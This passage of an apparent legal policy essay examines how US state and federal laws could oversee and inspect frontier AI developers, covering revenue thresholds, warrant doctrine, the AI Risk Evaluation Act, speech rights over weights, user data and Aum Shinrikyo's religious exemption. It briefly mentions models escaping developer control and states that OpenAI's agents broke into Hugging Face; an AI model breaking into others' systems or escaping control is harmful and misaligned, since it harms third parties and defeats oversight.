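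It therefore needs no safety framework, no registration in New York and no audit in Illinois. It also does not have to produce the short transparency report, because it uses its model only in its own offices, which New York's Act does not count as deployment. It must still avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, but officials might not hear about the model until it had hurt somebody.

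Under the 2025 text, the same laboratory would have been a large developer, because the test was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Using a model for everyday office work also counted as deployment. The laboratory would have needed a safety protocol, and the attorney general could have asked to read it.

If the laboratory started selling its model in 2028 and earned $800 million that year, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029. The first Illinois audit duty would begin about three months later, when the model could be several years old.

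Such laboratories exist. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product.

### Universities and the campaign against the RAISE Act

In late 2025 the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, paid for advertisements against the bill. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, puts their cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and says they could have reached more than two million people. In the advertisements, the group warned that the bill would slow down an industry with 400,000 jobs. Its members included Meta and IBM, as well as New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and several other universities.

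It is unclear how many of the universities knew about the campaign. Field asked them, and none commented. Some have ties to AI companies. Northeastern University's partnership with Anthropic gives 50,000 students and staff access to Claude models, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board. These ties give those universities a reason to care about the companies' interests, but they do not show that any university asked for the campaign.

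The arguments on record come from the AI Alliance (2025), which claimed in a letter to legislative leaders to represent academic experts and nonprofits as well as model developers. It warned that the bill would undermine New York's role as a centre of AI innovation. In its summary of the letter, the Alliance objects that developers would be liable for uses they cannot control, and that operation counts are an outdated trigger for regulation.

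The AI Alliance also criticised the university exemption, even though many of its members are universities. It said on its campaign page that the exemption ignores the dangers of models that academics build. It added that industry laboratories, often working with universities, had produced most of the advances behind New York's AI businesses. It warned that those laboratories might leave the state or stop working with academics there if they had duties that universities did not.

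The point about danger is correct, but it is a reason to narrow the exemption, not to defeat the bill as the Alliance wanted. The concern about joint projects is stronger. The amNewYork opinion article *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law* likewise complained that the exemption did not clearly protect partnerships between universities and companies, and raised concerns about Empire AI. The amended Act protects Empire AI by name, but a company in a joint project must still work out its own duties.

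The bill that the Alliance opposed already exempted universities' own research, so they had little to fear on that count. The advertisements may also have achieved little. The San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in both New York and California, and $25,000 is small by comparison. Governor Hochul's rewrite removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported this change before she signed the law.

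### Is revenue a good dividing line?

A revenue threshold is easy to apply because the figure is in a company's accounts, and officials can check it without access to a data centre. The $100 million test in New York's 2025 text required the developer to estimate what the computing power would have cost at average market prices. Using the same threshold everywhere also means that companies don't have to work out their status three times. The National Law Review reports that Hochul negotiated the change to align New York with California and create a "unified benchmark".

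Small companies also have less money for lawyers and safety staff. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group for start-ups, welcomed Hochul's amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for recognising start-ups' needs. The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, had objected to an earlier plan to base fines on a developer's total spending on computing power, arguing that this would penalise the resources that research depends on.

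The argument about cost is weaker than it looks for these developers, because the revenue threshold matters only to those that have already passed 10^26 operations, which costs well over $100 million at the prices above. A laboratory that can pay for such a run can afford to write down how it tests the resulting model. A start-up with ten employees, the usual example, falls outside these laws because it cannot train a frontier model.

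Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. It roughly tracks how many people pay for a company's products, which matters if the worry is misuse by customers. But it is not much help in judging the risk that a model will be stolen or escape its developer's control, which can happen before the first sale. A revenue test can also cover the wrong organisations, such as a university that meets the threshold because of its hospital income, which does not make its model more dangerous.

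For now, the gap probably affects very few laboratories. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models trained with more than 10^26 operations today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As training gets cheaper, more of those models will come from developers with little revenue. A law could apply the full duties to any developer that exceeds either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold, which would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue and still exempt most start-ups.

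The 2025 version of the RAISE Act also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if this cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that the final, amended version leaves them out. A small company can therefore copy many of a frontier model's abilities without becoming a frontier developer.

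### The older test in export controls

American export controls have long exempted research that the researchers intend to publish. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and treat showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Without an exemption, a professor might need a government licence before explaining an experiment to a doctoral student from abroad.

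The regulations therefore do not apply to technology that arises from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The principle goes back to President Reagan's 1985 directive, under which the government should classify research that it needs to keep secret.

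A sponsor may briefly review a paper to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but the work loses the exclusion if the sponsor can forbid publication. A project also loses it if its researchers later decide to keep the results secret. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology that a company lends to the laboratory remains controlled.

Researchers at companies, not only universities, can qualify for the Commerce Department's exclusion if they are free to publish their work and intend to. The State Department's separate rules for military technology limit a similar exclusion to accredited American institutions of higher learning.

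This test is easier to check than New York's. An official can read the funding contract to see whether a sponsor can veto publication, without inspecting the model. In the examples above, the university that publishes its methods would have a good claim to the exclusion, and the spin-out that keeps its improvements secret would not. New York's exemption does not mention publication, so a university could keep a frontier model to itself and still call the work academic research.

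But an intention to publish is not evidence that publication is safe. The exclusion developed around scientific papers, whose readers usually need to do much work of their own to repeat an experiment, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights has the finished result. The EU's rules have almost the opposite effect. An academic group may lose its research exclusion there by uploading its weights, while under American export law its plan to share them helps it qualify for the exemption.

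## Constitutional limits on inspecting AI companies in the United States

Neither the federal review nor the three state laws let an official enter a frontier developer's offices or demand a copy of its model. A legislature creating such a power would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and generally requires officials to get a warrant from a judge first. The amendment protects companies, private universities and churches, though a church might add a religious-freedom claim. It usually sets procedures that inspectors must follow.

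### When inspectors need a warrant

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco needed a warrant to inspect a tenant's home without his consent. During a routine annual inspection, the building's manager told a housing inspector that the tenant, Roland Camara, was living on part of the ground floor in breach of the building's permit. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the city brought a criminal complaint against him. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeal about Kansas dog kennels, Judge Hartz explains the Court's reasoning that, without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law calls for an inspection, how far the inspector may look, or whether the inspector has any authority to be there.

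But the Court also made the warrant easy to get. Camara's case concerned an administrative search, which checks compliance with regulation rather than looking for evidence of a crime. An inspector can get a warrant for such a search without suspecting a violation in the particular building, as long as the inspection follows a reasonable general standard, based for example on the type of building or the time since the last visit. By the same logic, a judge could approve a visit to a data centre because its owner had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and nobody had inspected the site for a year. In an emergency, officials may not need a warrant.

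The Court extended the rule to businesses on the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, where the owner of a locked warehouse had turned away a fire inspector.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

Three years later the Court began to make exceptions. Federal agents had broken the lock on a New York caterer's liquor storeroom to search for illegally refilled bottles. In *Colonnade Catering* (1970) the Court held that Congress could authorise inspections of liquor sellers without a warrant, because officials in England and the colonies had inspected them that way before the Fourth Amendment existed. The government still lost, because the statute allowed a fine for refusing entry but did not allow agents to break the lock.

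*United States v. Biswell* (1972) concerned a pawnbroker, federally licensed to sell sporting guns, who had two sawed-off rifles in his storeroom. Gun regulation had a much shorter history than liquor regulation, so the Court relied instead on the dealer's choice to enter a heavily regulated trade and accept a licence, and on the need for surprise, since a dealer can easily hide a gun while an inspector gets a warrant.

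The government then tried to apply the exception to almost every workplace in the country. The Occupational Safety and Health Act let federal inspectors search any covered workplace for hazards. An electrical and plumbing firm refused to let an inspector in, and the Court ruled for the firm in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Minimum-wage and working-hours rules apply to nearly all employers, so being subject to them does not make a business closely regulated. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* adds that the inspectors had unlimited discretion over which businesses to visit and when. The Court also doubted that surprise inspections required an exception, because an inspector can get a warrant without telling the business and then arrive unannounced.

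The Supreme Court treated mines differently in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), allowing inspections without warrants. Federal law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, against detailed safety standards. A quarry owner objected that federal regulation of quarries was recent. The Court rejected this argument, reasoning that if a long history were essential, the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. A regulator of frontier AI would rely most on this passage.

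*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard that held stolen cars, turned these decisions into a test. The industry must first be closely regulated. If it is, an inspection without a warrant must also meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without warrants are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The law limits the time, scope and frequency of inspections well enough to substitute for a warrant.

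The Court has not added to the list of such industries since. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it rejected Los Angeles's attempt to include hotels, noting that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mines and junkyards. It said that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

### Demands for records

*Patel* also covers demands for documents, which most laws on AI would involve. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the ordinance because it gave owners no precompliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they could be punished for refusing it.

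An inspector normally needs a warrant from a judge to enter private premises without consent, but an agency can demand records on its own authority by issuing an administrative subpoena. The subpoena must be limited in scope and relevant to a lawful purpose, and the recipient must be able to contest it before any penalty applies. Most recipients comply, so judges see only the rare dispute. If officers fear that a hotel's owner will alter the guest register before the hearing, *Patel* allows them to guard it until then. An order to preserve files would similarly protect a developer's training logs.

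The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Tells Second Circuit* (2026) argues that administrative subpoenas are unconstitutional unless a court approves them first. The Supreme Court has never required such approval, and requiring it would hamper almost every federal regulator.

A more immediate question is how meaningful the opportunity for review must be. In the Second Circuit's *Hudson Shore Associates Limited Partnership v. State of New York* (2025), landlords challenged a rent law that penalised them for ignoring a housing agency's requests for information. The state won, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Sheds Landlords’ Rent Stabilization Law Challenge Appeal* (2025). The same court, which hears federal appeals from New York, is now considering a harder case about New York City's requirement that Wheely, a chauffeur service, send it monthly records of every trip, including the pick-up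 and drop-off points. A company that sends late or incomplete records can be fined $100 to $500 per violation and lose its licence.

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Wheely's challenge in April 2026. According to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), she held that for-hire cars are a closely regulated industry and that the city's rules are reasonable. She added that the rules would stand even if the industry were not closely regulated, because a company can sue the city separately under a general New York procedure. Wheely replies that it can use that procedure only after it has refused to comply, received a citation and begun to accumulate fines. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026). Wheely's chief executive said in Giannotti's *Privacy ‘an asymmetrical risk’ for the rich* (2026) that he would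 take the case to the Supreme Court if necessary.

A win for the city would help AI regulators in New York in two ways. If a licensing regime for chauffeurs counts as close regulation, one for frontier models very likely would too. And a legislature that left a review step out of its law could point to the ordinary right to sue instead.

### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

In *Johnson v. Smith*, Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs at his home in Kansas, objected to a state law that allowed unannounced inspections of his kennel. Judge Hartz, writing for the Tenth Circuit, drew four factors from the Supreme Court's cases for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar regulation, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated.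 The court sent the case back for more evidence because Kansas had not shown that training kennels met the standard. The decision binds federal courts in Kansas and five nearby states. It does not bind those in California, where most frontier developers are based, but it is a careful guide to the Supreme Court's cases.

#### History and existing rules

A developer easily wins the argument from history, because no American official has ever had a general right to inspect AI laboratories without a warrant. Under *Dewey*, that lack of history weakens the government's case less for a new industry than for an old one, but only if the new industry is dangerous enough to compare with nuclear power.

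The existing rules are also thin, since the state laws mostly require disclosure and the federal review requires no licence. A frontier developer has never had to accept a federal licence and a yearly copy of the inspection rules, as the gun dealer in *Biswell* did. On Hartz's reading of *Patel*, a legislature cannot fix this by passing an inspection law and then citing that same law as proof of close regulation.

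A legislature could first regulate AI development itself by licensing large training runs and setting security standards for weights and containment rules for dangerous tests. A developer that accepted such a licence would have much less reason to be surprised by an inspection.

#### Other jurisdictions

In judging inspection laws, American courts have looked for similar regimes in federal law and in other states. When the Supreme Court decided *Burger*, 38 other states had junkyard laws like New York's. Hartz counted 34 states that regulate pet businesses, but only 20 that regulate boarding or training kennels and nine that allow unannounced inspections of them, and found nine too few. Three states have comparable laws for frontier AI, and none sends inspectors. The EU can inspect developers' European offices, but American courts would probably give its rules little weight because they are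 neither federal nor state law.

#### Danger

The regulator's best argument for inspecting AI companies is that AI development is dangerous. The state laws target catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, while hotels and kennels have no comparable record.

Courts disagree about how much weight to give danger. Hartz notes that three federal appeals courts treat it as one factor among several, while a fourth seems to require it. He also wanted evidence that regulating the particular business would reduce the harm. Kansas could not simply say that cruelty to animals is bad, because dog owners already watch how a trainer treats their pets. An AI developer might similarly argue that its customers and insurers already keep it careful. That argument is weaker than the dog trainer's because most people harmed by a stolen or escaped model would not be the developer's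 customers.

#### Which industry?

Much depends on how a court defines the industry. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to treat charter boats as part of the fishing industry, partly because federal rules already distinguished the two. Businesses usually want a narrow definition so that they can escape rules made for a more dangerous industry, but AI companies may prefer a broad one. "Software" or "artificial intelligence" includes spam filters and chess programs, which nobody could call inherently dangerous. "Training models above 10^26 operations" covers only a few companies, which describe that work as risky in their own safety reports.

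Exempting developers from one law because of their legal status might make it harder to justify inspecting them under another. If statutes repeatedly treat university laboratories or open-source developers as separate categories, those developers can argue that they belong to a separate industry that is not closely regulated. A similar argument helped Johnson, because Kansas issues a distinct licence for training kennels and many states do not regulate such kennels. The Kansas law also exempts universities from the licence it requires for laboratories that experiment on live animals.

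Frontier AI is probably not a closely regulated industry today. A comprehensive federal licensing law could change that, especially if Congress recorded detailed findings about the danger.

#### Whether it matters

Even then, the government would need to show that warrants are not enough. Hartz put the burden on the government to produce evidence from practice. He cited a case about precious-metals dealers, in which the state's chief examiner testified that only one dealer in three years had refused to show its records.

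It would be hard to show that inspecting frontier AI developers requires an exception to the warrant requirement. In *Barlow's*, the Court considered whether judges could handle warrants for workplaces across the whole country and concluded that they could. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a judge could easily approve a surprise visit to each of them several times a year. An engineer can delete a log in seconds, faster than anyone can hide a gun, but a warrant obtained in secret protects against that as well as an unannounced visit without one. Because the warrant requirement would hardly hinder an AI inspector, a legislature would be wise to accept it instead of relying on the exception in a new law. The American statute on chemical-weapons inspections also provides for warrants.

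### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give federal officials far more access than any American law does now. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every covered developer to take part. Developers would also have to supply, on request, the materials needed for the programme, which could include a model's code, weights and training data, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its architecture and training.

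The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Starting a training run for such a system is enough to be covered. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would probably cover both the imaginary laboratory with $3 billion and no sales and the university's spin-out company, which probably escaped New York's Act. It also has no exemption for universities, charities or open-source projects, although a university that trained a model purely for its own studies could argue that the model was not for use in commerce.

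A developer that failed to comply could not deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

By June 2026, the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025) showed no action on the bill beyond referral to the Senate's commerce committee. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. It is still worth examining because any serious federal inspection law would raise the same constitutional problems.

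#### Which demands would survive

The bill does not let officials enter premises, so the warrant cases matter less than *Patel*. The bill's main weakness is that it gives developers no way to contest a request before the fines begin. If the imaginary developer refused a request because it thought the Department had asked for too much, and a court took 333 days to rule against it, the developer would owe at least $333 million, the amount it paid to train the model. By comparison, the Los Angeles hotel owners in *Patel* faced fines of $1,000.

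The government could respond that a developer can sue to block the request before refusing it. Judge McMahon accepted a similar argument in Wheely's case. But the developer would need the judge to suspend the penalty very quickly, and other courts may decide that the right to ask for this is not enough.

The deployment ban doesn't make the bill's requests constitutional, even if a government lawyer argues that developers consent to them in return for permission to sell their models. In *Johnson v. Smith*, Kansas law treated accepting a licence as consent to inspection. Hartz reinstated the claim that this condition was unconstitutional, because a state may not make a licence depend on giving up a constitutional right. The government doesn't need consent if the underlying demand is reasonable.

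A court would probably treat the demands differently, depending on how much each one takes from the developer.

| Demand | In the bill? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Information on training and architecture | Yes | Valid if the developer can get review before fines |
| Code and weights | Yes | Valid with review, but open to dispute over copying and security |
| Complete training data | Yes | Likely to need narrowing, especially where it includes users' conversations |
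| Taking part in tests | Yes | Valid with review if the tests are remote |
| Entry to offices or data centres | No | Needs a new power, and a warrant or consent |

In such a dispute, a developer would find it hard to argue that the requested records were irrelevant. A demand for records must serve a lawful purpose, and a request is easier to call excessive when that purpose is narrow. This programme's broad purposes include measuring the risk that a model will escape control, developing containment plans and advising Congress on nationalisation. Almost any document a developer holds bears on one of these. A judge who wanted to protect the developer would have to rely on how burdensome the request was.

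*Review* (2025), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill gives the Department no power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the disclosure duty and the fine. That description may be right politically, but the government would have a weak legal claim to the exception for closely regulated industries, because the bill imposes almost no regulation beyond the demand for information.

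#### A version that could stand

The drafters could fix the bill without giving up much. For each request, the Department could state in writing which materials it wants and why. The developer could have ten days to object to a federal judge or an independent hearing officer, and the daily fine could start only if it still refused after losing. To prevent tampering, the developer would have to preserve the files from the moment it received the request.

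The present bill does not provide for on-site inspections. Congress could add them by letting judges issue administrative warrants under a published schedule, such as one visit a year to every covered developer and another after each new training run above the threshold. The schedule would prevent officials from targeting a company that had annoyed them, which was one of the Court's concerns in *Barlow's*. A separate emergency provision could cover a model that was already attacking computers.

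Such a law would delay a contested request by a few weeks. The delay matters if a developer is about to release a dangerous model, so Congress might suspend the fine during the dispute but keep the ban on deployment in force. The ban would give a company that sells access to its model a strong incentive to settle quickly, but it would raise a different constitutional issue if the company wanted to publish the model's weights.

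### Publishing code, weights and research

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and programmers have long argued that it covers code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government told him he needed an export licence under rules meant for weapons. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California, ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a proper review in court.

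The decision has less authority than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, but the government then relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a final ruling on the point. Another federal appeals court reached a similar view of source code in 2000. In 2001, in a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting the program. The order targeted what the program did when someone ran it, which the court gave the government more room to restrict than ideas.

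These cases suggest a ranking of AI materials by how strongly the Constitution protects them as speech. A research paper that explains a training method is ordinary speech, and the government would need an extremely strong reason to suppress it. Source code for an algorithm comes next, because engineers read it to learn how the algorithm works, but it also does something when a computer runs it.

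Model weights have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. Nobody reads a trillion numbers the way cryptographers read Bernstein's program, and people download weights mainly to run the model. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and that sharing them is part of how the field communicates. That is true of some releases, but it would not necessarily defeat a restriction aimed at what the model can do. The question is unsettled, and a court might well treat a small research model differently from one that can attack a power grid.

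The discussion above concerns a power to forbid publication. A power to inspect is much less vulnerable under the First Amendment, because a developer remains free to publish its model's code and weights after an official has read the code and tested the weights. An inspection could still violate the First Amendment if officials used it to punish a company for its political views or to find out which journalists had used its chatbot, but an ordinary safety test does neither.

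The Risk Evaluation Act combines the two kinds of power. Its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system, so a developer that had not satisfied the Department's requests could not lawfully post its weights. Once the developer has supplied everything requested, it may publish the model even if tests found it dangerous. But the bill doesn't limit how many requests the Department can make or how long it can take over them, so an official who disliked open models could hold up a release indefinitely. The Bernstein panel objected to this kind of discretion. A deadline, such as 30 days, and prompt judicial review would make the bill considerably less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

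#### Forced disclosure

The First Amendment also limits laws that compel speech, and developers could invoke that limit against demands for information. Two recent decisions in New York reached different results. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that Judge McMahon rejected the argument that New York City's trip-reporting rules for ride-share companies compelled speech. *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* (Berg, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down a city law that would have made delivery apps share customers' data with restaurants.

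Wheely sends its records to a regulator, while the delivery apps would have had to give theirs to other businesses. If courts regard that difference as important, confidential reports to an AI inspector are safer from constitutional challenge than duties to publish. The state laws on frontier AI rely heavily on publication. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech, for the state to publish. An AI developer could compare that requirement to being forced to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. California could reply that a safety framework describes what a company does, and that courts are more lenient toward requirements to disclose facts about a product. That reply seems stronger for a section on how the company guards its model weights than for one on how likely its models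 are to cause a disaster.

Letting an official read a company's test results in private intrudes more on its secrets than requiring it to publish a summary, but may raise fewer problems under the First Amendment. This gives legislators a reason to prefer inspection to transparency, though they have mostly done the opposite.

### Trade secrets and users' data

American law lets officials see trade secrets but restricts what they may do with them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. If the government promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them, it may owe the owner compensation. A company that hands over data knowing that the agency may disclose it has a much weaker claim. The wording of an inspection law can therefore affect whether a company is entitled to compensation.

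The Risk Evaluation Act has no confidentiality clause. Federal employees who leak trade secrets face up to a year in prison under a general criminal statute, and the freedom-of-information law exempts such secrets from public requests. But the bill provides for outside assessors, who are not federal employees and would need a duty of confidentiality written into the law or their contracts.

Copying is a bigger worry for model weights than for most secrets. If the Department of Energy held a copy of a frontier model, a foreign intelligence service would have a second place to steal it from. The Department guards nuclear secrets and may be more secure than many AI companies, but two copies are still harder to protect than one. Officials could often avoid this problem by testing the model on the developer's own machines. This is a form of managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits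 that protect secrets unrelated to what is being checked. A court would probably also find it easier to uphold, because officials would get the same information with less burden on the developer.

The people whose data an inspector finds may not know about the inspection. Developers store users' conversations, and some train on them, so a demand for "data used to train" a model could include someone's questions about an illness or a divorce. New York City's taxi data shows how such records can spread. In 2014, the city released records of 173 million taxi trips in response to a public records request. Giannotti reports that an analyst used celebrity photographs and gossip blogs to identify a cab the actor Bradley Cooper had taken and find that he had paid $10.50. Wheely says that the city's taxi commission has since admitted giving trip data to other government bodies 42 times, 13 of them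 without a subpoena or warrant. The commission's records officer stated that she has not released precise locations to the public since she took the job in 2021, but Wheely disputes that the commission's policy forbids such releases.

Users may also have constitutional rights that limit inspection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, even though the company owns the record. Conversations with a chatbot can be at least as revealing. If courts extend *Carpenter* to these conversations, a developer could not waive its users' protection by cooperating with an inspector. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when some companies may give the contents of messages to the government, but it is unclear how far it covers chatbots.

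For most safety inspections, officials do not need to know who said what. They could ask for a sample of conversations with the names removed, or run their own searches on the developer's system and take away only the totals. The taxi case shows that removing names does not guarantee anonymity, so taking only totals is better where it works.

An inspector may come across evidence of a crime, such as a user's plan to poison somebody. According to Justia, an administrative search is not unlawful merely because it may turn up criminal evidence. But in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), which concerned a fire at a furniture shop, the Supreme Court held that investigators who had found good reason to suspect arson needed a criminal warrant to keep gathering evidence for a prosecution. An AI inspector who found messages about the poisoning plan could report them, but the police would need their own warrant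 to search the rest of the user's account.

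## Religious organisations: Aum Shinrikyo and American church law

An American church has the same right as a company to insist on a warrant, and it can also object to an inspection on religious grounds. In Japan, Aum Shinrikyo secretly made a chemical weapon while it held the legal privileges of a religious organisation, and people still disagree about how far those privileges protected it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

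Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s. In August 1989 the Tokyo metropolitan government registered the group as a religious corporation. Officials had received complaints about it, but they had no legal ground to refuse. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report on the case from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the group had also lobbied hard, even picketing the agency deciding its application.

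Mullins (1997) explains in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* that a religious corporation could own buildings for worship, run businesses to support its religious work and pay less tax than a company. A group without the status could still worship and trade, but it didn't get the tax advantages. The status came from the 1951 Religious Corporations Act, which parliament designed to protect religious freedom after the state had suppressed many groups in the 1930s and 1940s.

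In November 1989 members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The group later made sarin, a nerve agent, in a building it presented as a shrine. In June 1994 its members released the gas in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800. These figures come from *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by the Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), which now monitors what remains of the group.

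### Did religious status delay the police?

The Senate staff made the strongest claim that registration protected Aum, writing that it gave the group "de facto immunity" from official oversight and prosecution. The law stopped authorities from investigating a registered group's religious activities or doctrine, and officials read this broadly enough to cover almost everything such a group did, including its businesses. The staff conceded that the police could investigate crimes, but Japanese officials and experts on cults had told them that this was nearly impossible in practice. The report does not name these officials or experts, and it gives the wrong year for the law.

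The staff also noted that Aum became much richer and more violent after 1989. Its net worth grew from less than 430 million yen at registration to more than 100 billion yen six years later, and tax advantages probably helped. But the violence had started earlier. In February 1989, six months before the registration, members killed a follower who wanted to leave.

Other evidence suggests that the status was not much of a legal barrier. Mullins reports that the tax office examined the records of 1,154 religious organisations in 1987 and found that 649 had under-reported their income. After the subway attack, some 2,000 police officers took part in a nationwide investigation of Aum's centres and arrested more than 200 members in eight weeks. Aum was still a religious corporation during those weeks and did not lose that status until December 1995.

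The police also had good evidence months before the attack. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reports the recollections of Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the criminal affairs bureau of the National Police Agency. In late September 1994, Kanagawa police told the agency about fumes that had killed plants near an Aum facility in Yamanashi prefecture. The agency had soil samples collected, and on 16 November its laboratory found sarin residue in them. The police raided the group on 22 March 1995, 126 days after that finding and two days after the subway attack.

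Kakimi attributes part of the delay to rules on jurisdiction. Each prefecture had its own police force, and the large Tokyo force needed a crime in Tokyo before it could search buildings in Yamanashi. That condition was met in February 1995, when Aum members kidnapped a notary's clerk in Tokyo. Producing sarin was also not a crime in itself until parliament passed a law against it in April 1995.

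Hesitation seems to have mattered too. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who campaigned for Aum's victims, writes that his colleagues warned the Kanagawa police about the group in September 1994. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, Kakimi said he felt responsible for "our indecision" over the search. According to an interview reproduced by CESNUR, an Italian centre that studies new religions, the national police chief at the time said the police had been told that Aum expected a raid on 22 March and might act first.

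Nobody knows how much of this hesitation was due to Aum's being a religion. Other agencies reportedly knew that its buildings violated construction and fire-safety laws but took no action, which rules on police jurisdiction do not explain. Aum's religious status most likely made officials reluctant to look into it in its early years, although the law allowed them to. By late 1994, when the police had physical evidence, jurisdiction and indecision probably mattered more.

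The status may also have contributed to the violence by giving Aum a valuable exemption to protect. Mullins cites a Japanese legal writer, Torii, who argues that Asahara's circle committed its crimes to keep the authorities from learning things that would cost the group its registration.

For AI, the reluctance is the more worrying part. An exemption can deter officials from actions it does not forbid, particularly if they fear being accused of persecution. A regulator who wrongly believed that the law barred inspection of a church's data centre would learn as little about it as if the law did.

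### What Japan changed afterwards

The authorities first took away Aum's legal status. The Tokyo District Court ordered the corporation dissolved in October 1995, and the order was upheld by the high court in December and the Supreme Court in January 1996. Members could still practise their religion as a voluntary association.

In December 1995 parliament amended the Religious Corporations Act. Mullins describes four main changes:

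- A corporation active in more than one prefecture answers to the national education ministry instead of a local government.
- Every corporation submits yearly documents on its officers, property and finances. Previously it only had to keep most of these in its own office.
- Members and others with a legitimate interest can see the documents.
- Officials can request further information and question a corporation's representatives.

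Officials may question a religious corporation only if they suspect certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as conduct that would justify dissolving it. They must first consult an advisory council that includes religious leaders. They can enter the corporation's premises to ask questions only if it consents, and they may not use the power to question for criminal investigations.

Most religious organisations opposed the amendment. The president of Soka Gakkai, the largest of Japan's newer religions, said the government was using Aum as a pretext to weaken his organisation, which supported an opposition party. Klein, a political scientist, describes what happened to other religious groups after Aum as "collateral damage" and collective punishment. Mullins agrees that many politicians had partisan motives, but considers the new duties reasonable for organisations that get tax advantages because they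 are supposed to serve the public.

#### Inspection after mass murder

Some officials wanted to go further and use a 1952 law against subversive organisations to ban Aum from recruiting, raising money and publishing its teachings. That law required evidence that the group had a political motive and was likely to commit more violence. In January 1997 the commission that decides such cases unanimously refused because it found too little evidence of future danger.

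But Aum survived, and as its members moved into small towns, residents organised against them. In 1999 parliament passed a law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. It allows the same commission to place such a group under surveillance for up to three years at a time if the group remains dangerous, for example because the leader behind the killings still influences it. The group must report its members, property and activities every three months, and security officials can enter its premises without its consent. The commission issued its first surveillance order against Aum in January 2000 and has repeatedly renewed it.

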